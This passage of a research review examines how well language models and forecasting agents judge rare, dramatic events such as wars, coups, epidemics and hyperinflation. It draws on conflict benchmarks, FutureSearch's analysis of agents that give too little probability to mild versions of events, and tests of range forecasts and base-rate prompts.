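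Escalation was not rare in this test, since it happened in one case out of five, and most of the 22 countries already had an armed conflict. The test therefore does not measure forecasts of a coup or a first outbreak of war. Both models are also several generations old, and Nemkova cautions that models built to reason at length may behave differently.

### The same models with more information

A later experiment gave the same two models much more information. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) tested them on 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. Each prompt included conflict statistics for the previous 60 days, economic and social indicators, and the forecasts of two conventional machine-learning models. The language models had to predict whether deaths over the next 14 days would exceed 130% of the recent level, which happened in 21%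 of cases.

| Five countries | Llama said yes | GPT-4o said yes | Deaths rose past the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country name only (150 cases) | 97% | 55% | 20% |
| With data (310 cases) | 37% | about 2% | 21% |

Given only the country's name, GPT-4o predicted far too many escalations in these five countries. Given the data, it correctly predicted one of 65. In Myanmar, where Llama had predicted escalation every time, it now missed all eight escalations. The two tests also differ in the length of the forecast period, but that is unlikely to explain such a reversal. Whether these models overpredict or underpredict violence seems to depend heavily on what the prompt contains, so a single test can't establish that a model has a fixed tendency to overpredict it.

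Nemkova and Indukuri mainly wanted to know whether the models improve when they review their own forecasts. In the most elaborate version, the model diagnosed why it was uncertain, for example because its sources conflicted, and then followed an instruction matched to that diagnosis. This raised Llama's F1 from 0.278 to 0.379, but its share of yes answers also rose from 37% to 54%, and its share of correct answers fell from 58% to 54%. Always answering yes would have given an F1 of 0.347, so much of the apparent improvement may come from answering yes more often. On 12 other countries, the elaborate version did slightly worse than a plain request to reflect.

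The researchers also converted each version's stated confidence into a probability, using a statistical correction fitted to the outcomes. The Brier scores were between 0.165 and 0.166 for every version of Llama. Forecasting the 21% base rate every time would score 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.166, so even after correction, Llama's probabilities were no more useful than the base rate.

An earlier study found a similar tendency to give each country a fixed answer. Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, asked GPT-4 and Llama-2 for monthly forecasts for Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran. The models chose among escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict and peace, and separately estimated the number of deaths. The researchers also converted the death estimates into the same four labels. Without any outside information, GPT-4's estimates led to a single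 label per country, repeated every month. (The published scores imply this, because they are exactly what a constant answer would produce.)

The study then added a summary of recent news and weekly death counts. GPT-4's labels became less accurate in Sudan (from 75% to 73%), Somalia (17% to 14%) and Iran (47% to 34%). Its average error on the number of deaths hardly changed in Sudan, grew in Somalia and fell by almost half in Iran. The results for the other two countries are not reliable. Ethiopia's figures are identical with and without the added information, and GPT-4's figures for Israel with news match Llama-2's without news, so someone probably copied them by mistake. The scores also measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the models chose "escalation" too often.

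### Conflict questions on ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* has many more questions about conflict than any of these studies. In the question bank that Karger and colleagues described, 3,220 of the 6,435 questions came from ACLED data. The published scores combine these questions with ones about the weather, share prices and other series, so they are little help in judging how well models forecast conflict.

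According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), all of the conflict questions follow one of two templates, which Murphy describes in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). One asks whether there will be more events of a certain type, such as protests in Sri Lanka, than the average over the past year. The other asks about a tenfold spike. For a country with no recent conflict deaths, such as Finland, the spike question amounts to asking whether more than ten people will die in conflict within 30 days. Murphy looked at 40 conflict questions from late 2025 and found that five of the 20 about any increase resolved "yes", while none of the 20 about tenfold spikes did.

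The spike questions are about the closest in the benchmark to a question about a sudden outbreak of war. The benchmark also includes dull events that are similarly uncommon. In Murphy's sample, none of ten chess players raised their rating by at least 1%, and nobody developed a vaccine for any of 20 diseases. If models gave higher probabilities to the spikes than to these events, that would be a rough first sign of a salience effect. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

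The outcomes are of little help with so few questions. Even if the true chance of a spike were 14%, 20 independent questions would produce no spikes about 5% of the time. The program for Murphy's own forecasting agent limits its answers to between 2% and 98%. The agent had no direct access to ACLED data and relied on web searches.

Systems that give low forecasts on spike questions might also not do so for other dramatic events. As Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes, AI developers now know what the benchmark's data questions look like and where the answers come from. A developer could easily teach a system that tenfold spikes almost never happen, which would improve its score without changing its forecasts about coups.

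### New wars and coups

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* comes closest to testing models on a new war. Its first questions are set on 27 February 2026, the day before Israel and the United States struck Iran. The models received news articles published up to that point and estimated the chance of direct American strikes. Their responses broadly described a situation moving toward open conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning was that the American military build-up had become hard to reverse. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks, and a higher probability to Washington choosing sanctions or diplomacy.

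A high forecast looks good in hindsight because the strikes happened, but this case cannot show how often the same models would predict wars that never happen. The researchers built their questions around 11 events that they picked as turning points in a war that had already begun, partly on the advice of five people who had been in the region. Crises that ended quietly could not be included, so a forecaster who always expected the worst would do well.

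Some of the 42 questions are about events that would be extreme even in a major war, such as the use of nuclear weapons or NATO joining the fighting. Exaggeration would be easier to see in these questions, but there are few of them and they all concern the same war. A fairer test would start from a list of crises drawn up before anyone knew how they would end, such as every large military build-up near a border over several years.

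Published tests of language models on coups seem to be missing altogether.

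## Agents that gave dramatic events too little probability

When GPT-4o received conflict data, it almost stopped predicting escalation, so language models do not always lean toward predicting violence. In May 2026, FutureSearch, a company that develops and sells AI forecasts, reported a different kind of underestimate in *Agents sometimes catastrophize*. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes considered only the most extreme version of an event, correctly explained why that version was unlikely, and used its low probability as the answer to the whole question, although much milder versions would also have counted.

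The company calls this catastrophizing, after the human habit of assuming the worst, but these agents considered the disaster and gave it a low probability.

### Three low forecasts

In each of the three published cases, the agent made its forecast as of October 2025, using only web pages saved by then. In one, it gave a 15% chance that the United States would carry out at least one confirmed drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela between 15 October and 31 December. Its reasons included Venezuela's Russian-supplied air defences, Congress's war powers, regional opposition, and analysts' view that there were too few American troops nearby for a full-scale invasion. Most of these obstacles to a large attack would not prevent a small one.

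On 24 December, the CIA used a drone to hit a dock that American officials believed a Venezuelan gang was using. The Intercept's *CIA Was Behind Venezuela Drone Strike, Source Says* (2025) reports that nobody was there and nobody died, and describes the strike as the first known American attack on Venezuelan territory. The agent had considered a covert CIA operation but wrongly assumed it would not involve a drone strike or airstrike, which partly explains its low forecast. FutureSearch calls the outcome surprising, and 15% may not have been far off.

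The second question asked whether the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, would inspect any Iranian nuclear site other than the Bushehr power plant in the last quarter of 2025. The agent gave 7%. It noted that Iran's parliament had suspended cooperation with the IAEA in June, and that Iran had ended the 2015 nuclear deal on 18 October and declared a newer inspection agreement void two days later. But the main dispute was over the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow, attacked in June, and the question also covered sites that nobody had bombed.

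Inspectors did get into some undamaged facilities, which was the mild version of the event. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 12 November, lists seven inspections or design checks at four such facilities in Tehran after 6 October. The extreme version, access to the bombed sites, had not happened. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that those sites were still closed to inspectors later that month.

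Missing information may also have lowered this forecast. FutureSearch writes that the IAEA had been quietly inspecting the undamaged sites since late August. According to the IAEA's report, the August inspections were at Bushehr, and by early October inspectors had visited only one of the other facilities, a research reactor in Tehran. An agent limited to pages from October might not have known about even that visit.

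The third question asked whether the Israeli and Lebanese governments would say publicly, by 31 December, that they had begun direct bilateral negotiations. The agent gave this a 3% probability because the two countries had no diplomatic relations, the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah was opposed, and an American initiative had collapsed on 20 October. It took "direct bilateral negotiations" to mean formal peace talks. The question resolved "yes" after civilian representatives of both governments sat at one table, with an American chairing, at the UN peacekeepers' headquarters in Naqoura. People could reasonably disagree about whether a meeting chaired by a third country is bilateral, so the 3% may partly reflect a strict reading of the rules.

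Only the Venezuelan event is dramatic in the way a coup or war is. The other two, in Iran and Lebanon, are steps toward cooperation. An agent that gives an inspection in Iran a 7% chance also gives a 93% chance that Iran will keep inspectors out of every site except Bushehr until the new year. The Iranian and Lebanese forecasts therefore overestimated how long a confrontation would last, so they are weak evidence that models underestimate conflict.

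### The arithmetic of the error

The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of all the versions that would count as that event, provided the versions do not overlap. The table uses invented numbers and splits the Venezuelan question into three versions. It classifies each possible future by its most severe attack, so an air campaign, which also includes a first strike, is counted only once.

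| Most severe attack by 31 December | Probability | This or something worse |
|---|---|---|
| Mild: one strike on an empty target | 10% | 17% |
| Medium: several strikes that kill people | 5% | 7% |
| Extreme: an air campaign or invasion | 2% | 2% |
| None | 83% | – |

The correct answer is 10 + 5 + 2 = 17%. An agent that considers only the extreme version answers 2%, which is too low by a factor of more than eight, even though the agent has estimated the probability of that version correctly.

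The size of the error depends on which events count as a yes. If only an air campaign or invasion counted, 2% would be correct. The error can lower forecasts of coups and wars, which have milder versions such as failed attempts and border clashes, but it can't lower a forecast of a leader's death, which has no milder version. An agent that always assumes a coup means tanks in the capital and a new government would underestimate coup attempts more than successful coups.

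FutureSearch advises users to tell the model explicitly which range of outcomes they have in mind. This could overcorrect. In Zhu and Griffiths' Bayesian sampler, with ten cases and b = 1, a forecaster would give the three versions 16.7%, 12.5% and 10%, a total of 39%, but would give 22.5% if asked once about any strike at all. Listing the versions helps an agent that has overlooked some of them, but the sum then needs checking against a direct estimate of the whole event.

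### How reviewers looked for errors

The three cases come from BTF-2 (Bench to the Future 2), a set of 1,417 yes-or-no questions about the last months of 2025. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the set and the search for errors. Each question comes with a frozen archive of about 10,000 web pages, so an agent can research it without seeing the outcome. The Opus 4.6 agent had a short prompt with no advice on forecasting. Its Brier score of 0.131 was the best of the four agents compared.

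Searching for bad forecasts invites hindsight bias, because a reasonable forecast of 15% looks like a mistake once the event has happened. Liptay and colleagues therefore built a stronger forecaster to compare against. Their methods included averaging several runs, using forecasts on related questions and correcting for past miscalibration. On 1,367 of the questions, the stronger forecaster scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for the Opus agent.

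Expert human forecasters then read the Opus agent's work on 130 questions, roughly the 5% with the worst scores and the 5% on which the agent did worst relative to the stronger forecaster. The experts judged most of the forecasts to be high quality but found significant reasoning errors in 24. Liptay and colleagues describe five kinds of error, including judging only the extreme version of an event, but do not say how many of the 24 were of this kind.

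In one published case, the Opus agent gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a bill on recycling and reuse by the end of the year, mainly because the house had repeatedly scheduled the vote without holding it. The stronger forecaster gave 70%, since Brazil was about to host a UN climate summit and would want an achievement to present. The bill passed. Because the stronger forecaster had identified the reason beforehand, the 30% looks more like a mistake than bad luck. FutureSearch does not report the stronger forecaster's probabilities in its account of the Venezuelan, Iranian and Lebanese cases, though its public dataset includes them.

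The comparison still involves some hindsight. The second group contains the questions on which the stronger forecaster scored better, and scores depend on outcomes. If the Brazilian bill had failed, the Opus agent would have scored better, and the question would not have been in that group. Liptay and colleagues also acknowledge that their forecaster may have done well partly because they had fitted it too closely to these questions.

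As a further check, they ran the Opus agent again and kept only the errors that recurred. This excludes one-off answers but not reasonable forecasts that missed by bad luck, because the agent's answers tend to be similar from run to run, with a typical standard deviation of 8 points on 200 difficult questions. Leaked information about the outcomes, which Metaculus describes as a common problem in tests on past events, can't explain the low forecasts, since it would have raised them.

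The same review also found overestimates. In October 2025, Nigeria's university lecturers' union was holding a two-week warning strike. The Opus agent gave a 72% chance on its first run and 75% on its second that the union would call another national strike of at least a week before the end of the year. It relied on a warning from the union's president that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". He had also said that the union would meet before deciding, but the agent left this out of its final reasoning. The stronger forecaster gave 30%, and no such strike took place. The agent took a dramatic threat at face value, which is much closer to the error the availability account predicts.

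FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* reports mistakes in both directions. The Opus agent gave 95% to another amendment of the European Union's nuclear sanctions on Iran by the end of the year, because there had been one every two or three months. There was none, because the September package had already dealt with the deadline that prompted the earlier amendments. The agent also gave 85% to a fall of at least 8% in the Argentine peso, which lost about 5%, and only 25% to a turnout of 1.3 million in New York's mayoral election, where 2.2 million people voted. In all three cases, the agent expected a past pattern to continue although its cause had gone or was about to go.

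### Calibration on the whole question set

Some unlikely events will happen in any set of 1,417 questions, so three surprises are not evidence of poor calibration. If three independent events have chances of 15%, 7% and 3%, the probability that all three happen is about 1 in 3,200, but that figure would be relevant only if someone had picked the three questions before the outcomes were known.

Reviewing only bad scores can also hide errors. If an agent gives 5% to each of 100 events with a true chance of 15%, about 85 of them will not happen, and the agent will get excellent scores on those even though its forecasts were too low. Liptay and colleagues note that their review neglected questions where the agent was right for the wrong reason. So the 24 errors don't show that agents' forecasts are too low on average or that this error is rare.

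Averages over the whole question set are better evidence of whether forecasts were too high or too low, and they suggest that older models' forecasts were too high. The questions come from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), in which Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the original 1,499 questions. The models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%, while 29% of the events happened.

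The Opus 4.6 agent was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.005. This error is the average squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies within groups of similar forecasts. Its square root is the largest possible gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, so the agent's forecasts were at most about 7 percentage points too high or too low overall. The older models' forecasts were 8 to 13 points too high.

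Liptay and colleagues also report a "sag" in the individual agents' calibration curves, similar to that of human forecasters on Metaculus and prediction markets. This presumably means that the curves fall below the diagonal, so events happened less often than the agents forecast. If so, the Opus agent usually gave events too much probability, and the three cases are exceptions.

None of these figures measures calibration at low probabilities separately. If a fifth of the agent's forecasts were 5% and those events happened 12% of the time, the calibration error would rise by only 0.001. BTF-2 also contains few very rare events, because Bosse and colleagues told the model that wrote the questions to choose events with a chance between 5% and 95%.

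Wrong outcomes in the data are another problem at low probabilities. AI agents determined the outcomes, and when an expert checked 100 of them, one "yes" should have been "no". If that rate also applied to events with a 2% chance, about a third of their "yes" outcomes would be wrong. Liptay and colleagues later removed questions with a risk of incorrect outcomes, which should have reduced the problem.

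FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the results. Its forecasting service uses the stronger agent, according to its dataset announcement, so errors that a plain Opus agent makes and the stronger one avoids help advertise the service. In an earlier article, *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, the company disclosed that much of its work would become obsolete if simple systems could outperform human forecasters. The BTF-2 paper declares no competing interests. Outsiders can check part of the work, because the dataset contains the questions, the outcomes and the stronger agent's reasoning.

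FutureSearch has not published a count of this error in newer models. On its next question set, BTF-3, which it ran between June and August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a Brier score of 0.116 on yes-or-no questions, better than GPT-6 Astra's 0.137. FutureSearch found that on most of the questions where Opus 5 beat the other models by the most, it had correctly forecast that something was unlikely to happen by a deadline, so the other models' probabilities on those questions were too high. This is only weak evidence that the other models generally overestimate. In BTF-2, 73% of questions resolved "no", and if BTF-3 resembles it, most of the largest wins would involve events that didn't happen.

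### Why a vivid picture can push a forecast either way

The Venezuelan case is compatible with the idea that vivid events distort forecasts, because a vivid picture can raise or lower a probability. If the model bases its probability on how easily it can describe an invasion, a vivid picture makes the forecast too high. If the model instead lists what would have to go right for the invasion to happen, the same picture can lower the forecast, because each added detail is another obstacle. An attack that has to get past four independent obstacles, with a 50% chance at each, happens about 6% of the time, compared with 50% for an attack that faces only one.

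Detailed scenarios affected Tetlock's experts in the first way, by making the events more believable to them. The Opus agent's forecast for Venezuela fits the second. One possible reason is that agents write out arguments for and against before giving a number, and there are many arguments against a large attack happening. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same model gives dramatic events higher probabilities when it doesn't write out arguments first.

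Both errors can also affect a single forecast. Suppose vividness doubles an agent's estimate for the extreme version in the table from 2% to 4%, and the agent ignores the other two versions. It then answers 4% when the correct answer is 17%. A forecast that is too low therefore doesn't rule out a salience effect.

Researchers could separate the two errors by asking about milder and more severe versions of the same event. The original question set already includes some suitable groups, such as the questions on whether Poland or Romania will confirm that a Russian drone or missile has entered its airspace, whether a NATO country will shoot down a Russian drone, and whether one will shoot down a crewed Russian military aircraft. It also includes the extreme version of the Iranian question, whether inspectors will get into Fordow or Natanz. An agent that judges only extreme versions would give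 almost the same low probability to the mild and severe questions in each group. This test doesn't depend on outcomes, so it avoids the selection problem in the three published cases.

Reviewers could also look for the error in forecasts of events that are still undecided. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) contains forecasts and reasoning from three AI forecasting companies, FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen, along with human experts' forecasts for some events. A reviewer could mark every rationale that covers only the extreme version of an event, and later compare how often those events happened with their forecast probabilities.

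## Forecasts of epidemics, hyperinflation and other runaway growth

A forecaster that considers only the extreme version of an event ignores most of the possible outcomes. A forecast of a quantity, such as next month's measles cases, has to cover the range of outcomes explicitly, so overstating the extremes means setting the top of that range too high.

Forecasters usually describe the range with quantiles. A 90% quantile of 900 cases means that the forecaster sees a 90% chance of fewer than 900 cases and a 10% chance of more. If the quantiles are correct, about ten outcomes in 200 independent forecasts should exceed the 95% quantile. If 40 do, the quantiles are too low and the forecaster understates extreme values. If none do, the quantiles are almost certainly too high. After only 20 forecasts, seeing none is weak evidence that the quantiles are too high, because it happens 36% of the time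 even when they are correct.

This check counts the misses but ignores their size. The usual score for a quantile, the pinball loss, includes it. For a 90% quantile q and a true value y, the loss is

0.9 × (y − q) if y is above q, and 0.1 × (q − y) if y is below q

If the true value is 300 cases, the penalty is 60 points for a 90% quantile of 900 and about 900,000 points for one of 9 million. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this penalty to the whole distribution, and lower scores are better.

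### Simulated epidemics and a linear control

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models made worse range forecasts for quantities whose growth accelerates and then turns. They tested about 30 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

Their most controlled test used 50 simulated epidemics. The simulation divides a population of up to a million into susceptible, infectious and recovered people, which gives this type of model the name SIR. Each day,

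new infections = β × S × I / N

where β is the transmission rate, S and I are the numbers of susceptible and infectious people, and N is the population. Infections grow exponentially while nearly everyone is still susceptible. At some point between day 70 and day 149, a public-health intervention cuts β by 30 to 70%, and cases peak and decline. The language models saw the first 60 days as a list of numbers without any label, and gave five quantiles for dates up to 210 days later.

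Continuing the early trend gives absurd results. If 15% of infectious people recover each day and each case initially infects 2.5 others, both within the simulation's range, infections grow by 22.5% a day. At that rate, the number of infections would be about 3 × 10¹⁸ times as high after another 210 days.

The more capable models detected the exponential trend and extrapolated it more aggressively. Their upper quantiles rose with the trend, while their lower quantiles did not change. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62, on a scale where +1 means that more capable models always forecast better and −1 means that they always forecast worse. For series that grew by a steady amount and then dropped, the correlation was +0.61, so a sudden drop makes more capable models forecast worse only when the growth before it accelerates.

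### Measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation

Merrill and colleagues then gave the models real data, again without labels.

| Series | Time ahead | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices, 19 US cities, from 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
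| Measles cases, US states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
| Measles cases, US states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |

The researchers chose the first three because they knew the growth had ended, so any forecaster who extended the trend was bound to do badly. Measles is a fairer test, since it includes all 1,339 usable state seasons from before the vaccine. But the measles result depends heavily on the three Mistral models. Without them, the correlation at 16 weeks weakens from −0.40 to −0.20, which could easily be due to chance. Influenza, which overshoots much less than measles, showed no such effect.

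The pattern also appeared in FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. For quantities such as treasury and territory, the correlation fell from +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead.

### Usually too low, occasionally far too high

Despite these results, the models' forecasts were often too low. Outcomes should exceed the 90% quantile only 10% of the time. In the measles forecasts for 16 weeks ahead, 79% of outcomes exceeded it, and in the game, 39% did at the longest horizon. In both cases, the more capable models came closer to 10%.

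More capable models could still score worse because a few extreme misses can greatly raise the average CRPS. On measles, the Mistral models had an average CRPS of about 400 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Grok 4.1 averaged more than 100,000.

The ranking therefore depends on measuring errors in raw numbers. Suppose again that the true value is 300 cases. In raw numbers, a 90% quantile of 9 million receives a far larger penalty than one of 30. On a logarithmic scale, the penalty is 0.9 × ln 10 = 2.1 for the quantile of 30 and only 0.1 × ln 30,000 = 1.0 for the quantile of 9 million. Merrill and colleagues regard the size of the overshoot as the failure a score should capture. But a hospital planner would probably throw out a forecast of 9 million cases and might act on one of 30, so the lower forecast could do more harm.

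Other tests of range forecasts also point to too little weight on extreme values. In *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), 11 models gave ranges that were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, but even the best model's ranges did so only 79% of the time. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked models for ranges that were 99% certain to contain the answer to a rough estimation question, and on average 65% did. Some of the errors are at the low end of the range. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which describes the game questions, reports that about half of the treasury outcomes at long horizons fell below the models' 10% quantile, which means the models understated the chance of a collapse in those cases.

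### Model size and post-training

Capable models differ from weaker ones in size, training data and much else. To separate the effects of size and post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. These were the models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. Each version continued the numbers from each of 100 simulated epidemics ten times. The table shows the CRPS at 210 days. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest 10% of epidemics.

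| Version | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, before post-training | 190 | 3,100 |
| 70 billion, after post-training | 230 | 1.1 million |
| 405 billion, before post-training | 680 | 67,000 |
| 405 billion, after post-training | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |

Larger model size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and the two together made them worse than either did alone. In the smaller model, post-training barely changed the typical forecast but increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of epidemics. In the larger model, it increased the error that much in 63% of epidemics and also made the typical forecast much worse. Post-training never had an effect that large on steadily growing series.

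The comparison does not show which part of post-training is responsible, because Meta's process combines learning from human feedback with instruction and safety training. It also covers only one model family, which is fairly old, and uses continuations of a number list instead of stated quantiles.

### Why yes-or-no questions miss the effect

Suppose two forecasters both give a 20% chance of more than 500 cases, but the first has a 90% quantile of 900 cases and the second has one of 9 million. If there turn out to be 300 cases, both get a Brier score of 0.04 on whether cases will exceed 500, because the score is unaffected by the second forecaster's absurd quantile.

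CRPS does reveal it, because CRPS amounts to the sum of the Brier scores at every possible threshold. At each of the roughly 9 million thresholds between 900 and 9 million, the second forecaster gives at least a 10% chance that the outcome will be higher, which adds at least 0.01 to the score, for a total of at least about 90,000.

Merrill and colleagues confirmed this by converting the quantile forecasts from the game into probabilities that the outcome would exceed the median result. For the quantities that can fall sharply, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.51 when the forecasts were scored with CRPS and +0.50 when the same forecasts were scored with the Brier score. In the measles data, the Brier correlation was positive at all nine thresholds they tried. The more capable models were better at judging which side of a threshold the outcome would fall on, even though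 they sometimes set their upper quantiles far too high.

A benchmark made only of yes-or-no questions can therefore rank models correctly on those questions and still miss dangerous errors in the probabilities they give to extreme outcomes. Adding a few questions about extreme thresholds would not change the ranking much under the Brier score, which hardly penalises overstated small risks. Researchers would have to check calibration on those questions separately or score the whole forecast distribution. The Metaculus bot tournaments are less vulnerable because they also include questions about quantities.

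### Worlds that can run a thousand times

A real epidemic happens once, so nobody can observe how likely its outcome was, but a simulation can be rerun from the same point with different random numbers. If a flood strikes a simulated city in 15 of 1,000 runs, its probability is about 1.5%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. A later version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used this method to score forecasts against probabilities instead of single outcomes. The models read a report on the simulated world before they forecast.

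This study tested rare events directly, using simulators that include Micropolis, the open-source release of the city-building game SimCity. On 940 Micropolis questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less, the true average was 1.5%, while the 24 models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The more capable models overshot less. On 300 rare events in FreeCiv, the true average was 2% and the models' averages ranged from 13% to 34%.

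These gaps exaggerate the models' error because the researchers selected the questions by their true probability, which can't be fully determined from the report. If half of all events had a 1% chance and the other half 59%, and the report gave no way to tell them apart, a calibrated forecaster would give every event 30% and would seem to overstate the rare ones by 29 points. In FreeCiv, a base rate calculated from the other games averaged 17% on the rare events, not far below the models' 21%.

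The other FreeCiv questions are evidence against a general upward bias. On events whose true probabilities averaged 50%, the models' forecasts averaged 31%. On events that were about 98% likely, every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The forecasts changed little with the true probabilities and stayed in the low to middle range, which resembles compression toward a point below 50%.

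The same models also gave ranges that should have contained 90% of the game's outcomes but contained only 22% to 77%, depending on the model, because the ranges were too narrow, in the wrong place or both. So a model can give a rare event too high a probability when asked about it directly, yet leave too many extreme values outside its range when asked for a quantity.

Greater capability had harmed forecasts in the earlier test, but in this version more capable models forecast the game's quantities better at every horizon, with an overall correlation of +0.59. The new questions about quantities left out treasuries, the most volatile quantity in the earlier test, and extended no more than 150 turns ahead. The correlation was also positive, at +0.75, for simulated epidemics in which the report included the population (5,000) and the properties of the disease, but only seven of the 24 models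 beat a forecast made by applying the SIR equations to the numbers in the report.

### Extrapolation or availability?

Availability bias is unlikely to explain the runaway forecasts, because the models produced them from unlabelled numbers that nothing linked to a famous disaster. The models could have produced the same forecasts just by extending the curve.

Naming the country and start date turned the COVID-19 correlation positive, to +0.39. In the measles data, telling the models that the numbers described a communicable disease weakened the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. If vivid memories were the cause, naming the subject should have made both correlations more negative. This evidence is indirect, since the correlations compare models with one another and do not show whether naming the subject raised or lowered their quantiles. The models may also have remembered how COVID-19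 developed.

Telling the models the subject made no difference to their hyperinflation forecasts, although four models asked about the 12 episodes identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. In a forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but it still followed the trend and gave medians about seven million times too high.

A forecasting system can avoid this error by using equations, not the language model, to calculate growth. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) used a language model only to estimate how much contact people would have, and calculated infections with an epidemiological model. The combined system's forecasts of hospitalisations in the autumn 2020 COVID-19 wave had an average error score of 1,298, compared with 3,047 to 4,148 for three statistical methods.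 Here too, the language model's training data may have included the outcome of the wave.

A direct test would give the same model the same numbers under different labels, such as deaths from a new disease and downloads of an accounting program. Some series would accelerate and others would stay flat. The table shows how each mechanism would change the upper quantiles if it acted alone.

| Series | Label | Extrapolation | Availability |
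|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | Dull | Too high | About right |
| Accelerating | Dramatic | Too high | Too high |
| Flat | Dull | About right | About right |
| Flat | Dramatic | About right | Too high |

The first and last rows separate the two explanations. Labels can complicate the comparison because they may carry real information, since diseases spread in ways that downloads do not. A simulator avoids this problem if its rules are new to the model and each report describes them fully. Researchers could then call the same event a massacre in one report and a filing error in another without changing its true probability.

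The existing Micropolis questions allow a rougher comparison, because they include dramatic events, such as monster attacks and nuclear meltdowns, and dull ones, such as changes in a city's size class and the amount of rubble on the map. Lee and colleagues combine all the rare events in their main results, but they released the individual forecasts, so anyone could compare dramatic and dull events with the same true probability.

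## Base-rate prompts and statistical correction

Someone who suspects that a model overstates rare events can prompt it to start from how often such events have happened, or use a formula to adjust the probability it gives. Both methods are easy to use and popular with bot makers, but there is little evidence about how either affects small probabilities.

### An experiment with 38 prompts

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B 100 yes-or-no questions from *ForecastBench*. The questions resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked for a probability between 0% and 100%. Each of the other 37 prompts added or changed one thing, such as asking for a list of pros and cons or promising a $100 tip for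 a perfect forecast.

Two of the prompts were directly about base rates. "Base Rate First" asked for the historical frequency of similar events, then told the model to adjust that figure for the case at hand. "Frequency-Based Reasoning" asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. The table compares them with some of the other prompts. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

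| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | −0.014 | 42.7% | 15.2 points |
| Base Rate First | −0.011 | 42.8% | 15.9 points |
| Multiple Reference Classes | −0.004 | 44.3% | 13.9 points |
| Warning about overconfidence | 0.000 | 45.8% | 13.7 points |
| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.030 | 47.6% | 19.9 points |

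The two base-rate prompts had the best results of all 37, but with that many prompts, some will look good by luck. After a correction for the number of prompts, neither improvement is statistically significant. Judging by the test statistics, the published table applies this correction twice, but applying it once still gives p = 0.13 and p = 0.25. Both improvements were significant in a simpler analysis, which doesn't account for all four models answering the same questions.

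The harm from the Bayesian prompt is much better established. Its instructions were to start from a prior probability and give a new estimate after each piece of information. This moved the forecasts further from 50% but made them less accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it.

The base-rate prompts lowered the average forecast by only about 2.5 points. On a set of questions where 30% of events happened, that reduction would by itself improve the Brier score by about 0.007. Much of the small gain could therefore come from lower forecasts overall rather than better judgement of individual questions. The shift is about 0.10 in log-odds, which would lower a 5% forecast to 4.5%.

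Few of the questions seem to have been about rare events. The published examples include whether Ukraine would regain Crimea by the end of 2024, but also whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature a week later. There are no separate results for unlikely events, and better forecasts on them would barely change the overall score. If ten of the 100 questions had a true probability of 2%, and a prompt cut the forecasts on those from 10% to 5%, the average Brier score would improve by about 0.0006, a tenth of the standard error in this experiment. A base-rate prompt could therefore be quite useful for rare events without the experiment detecting it.

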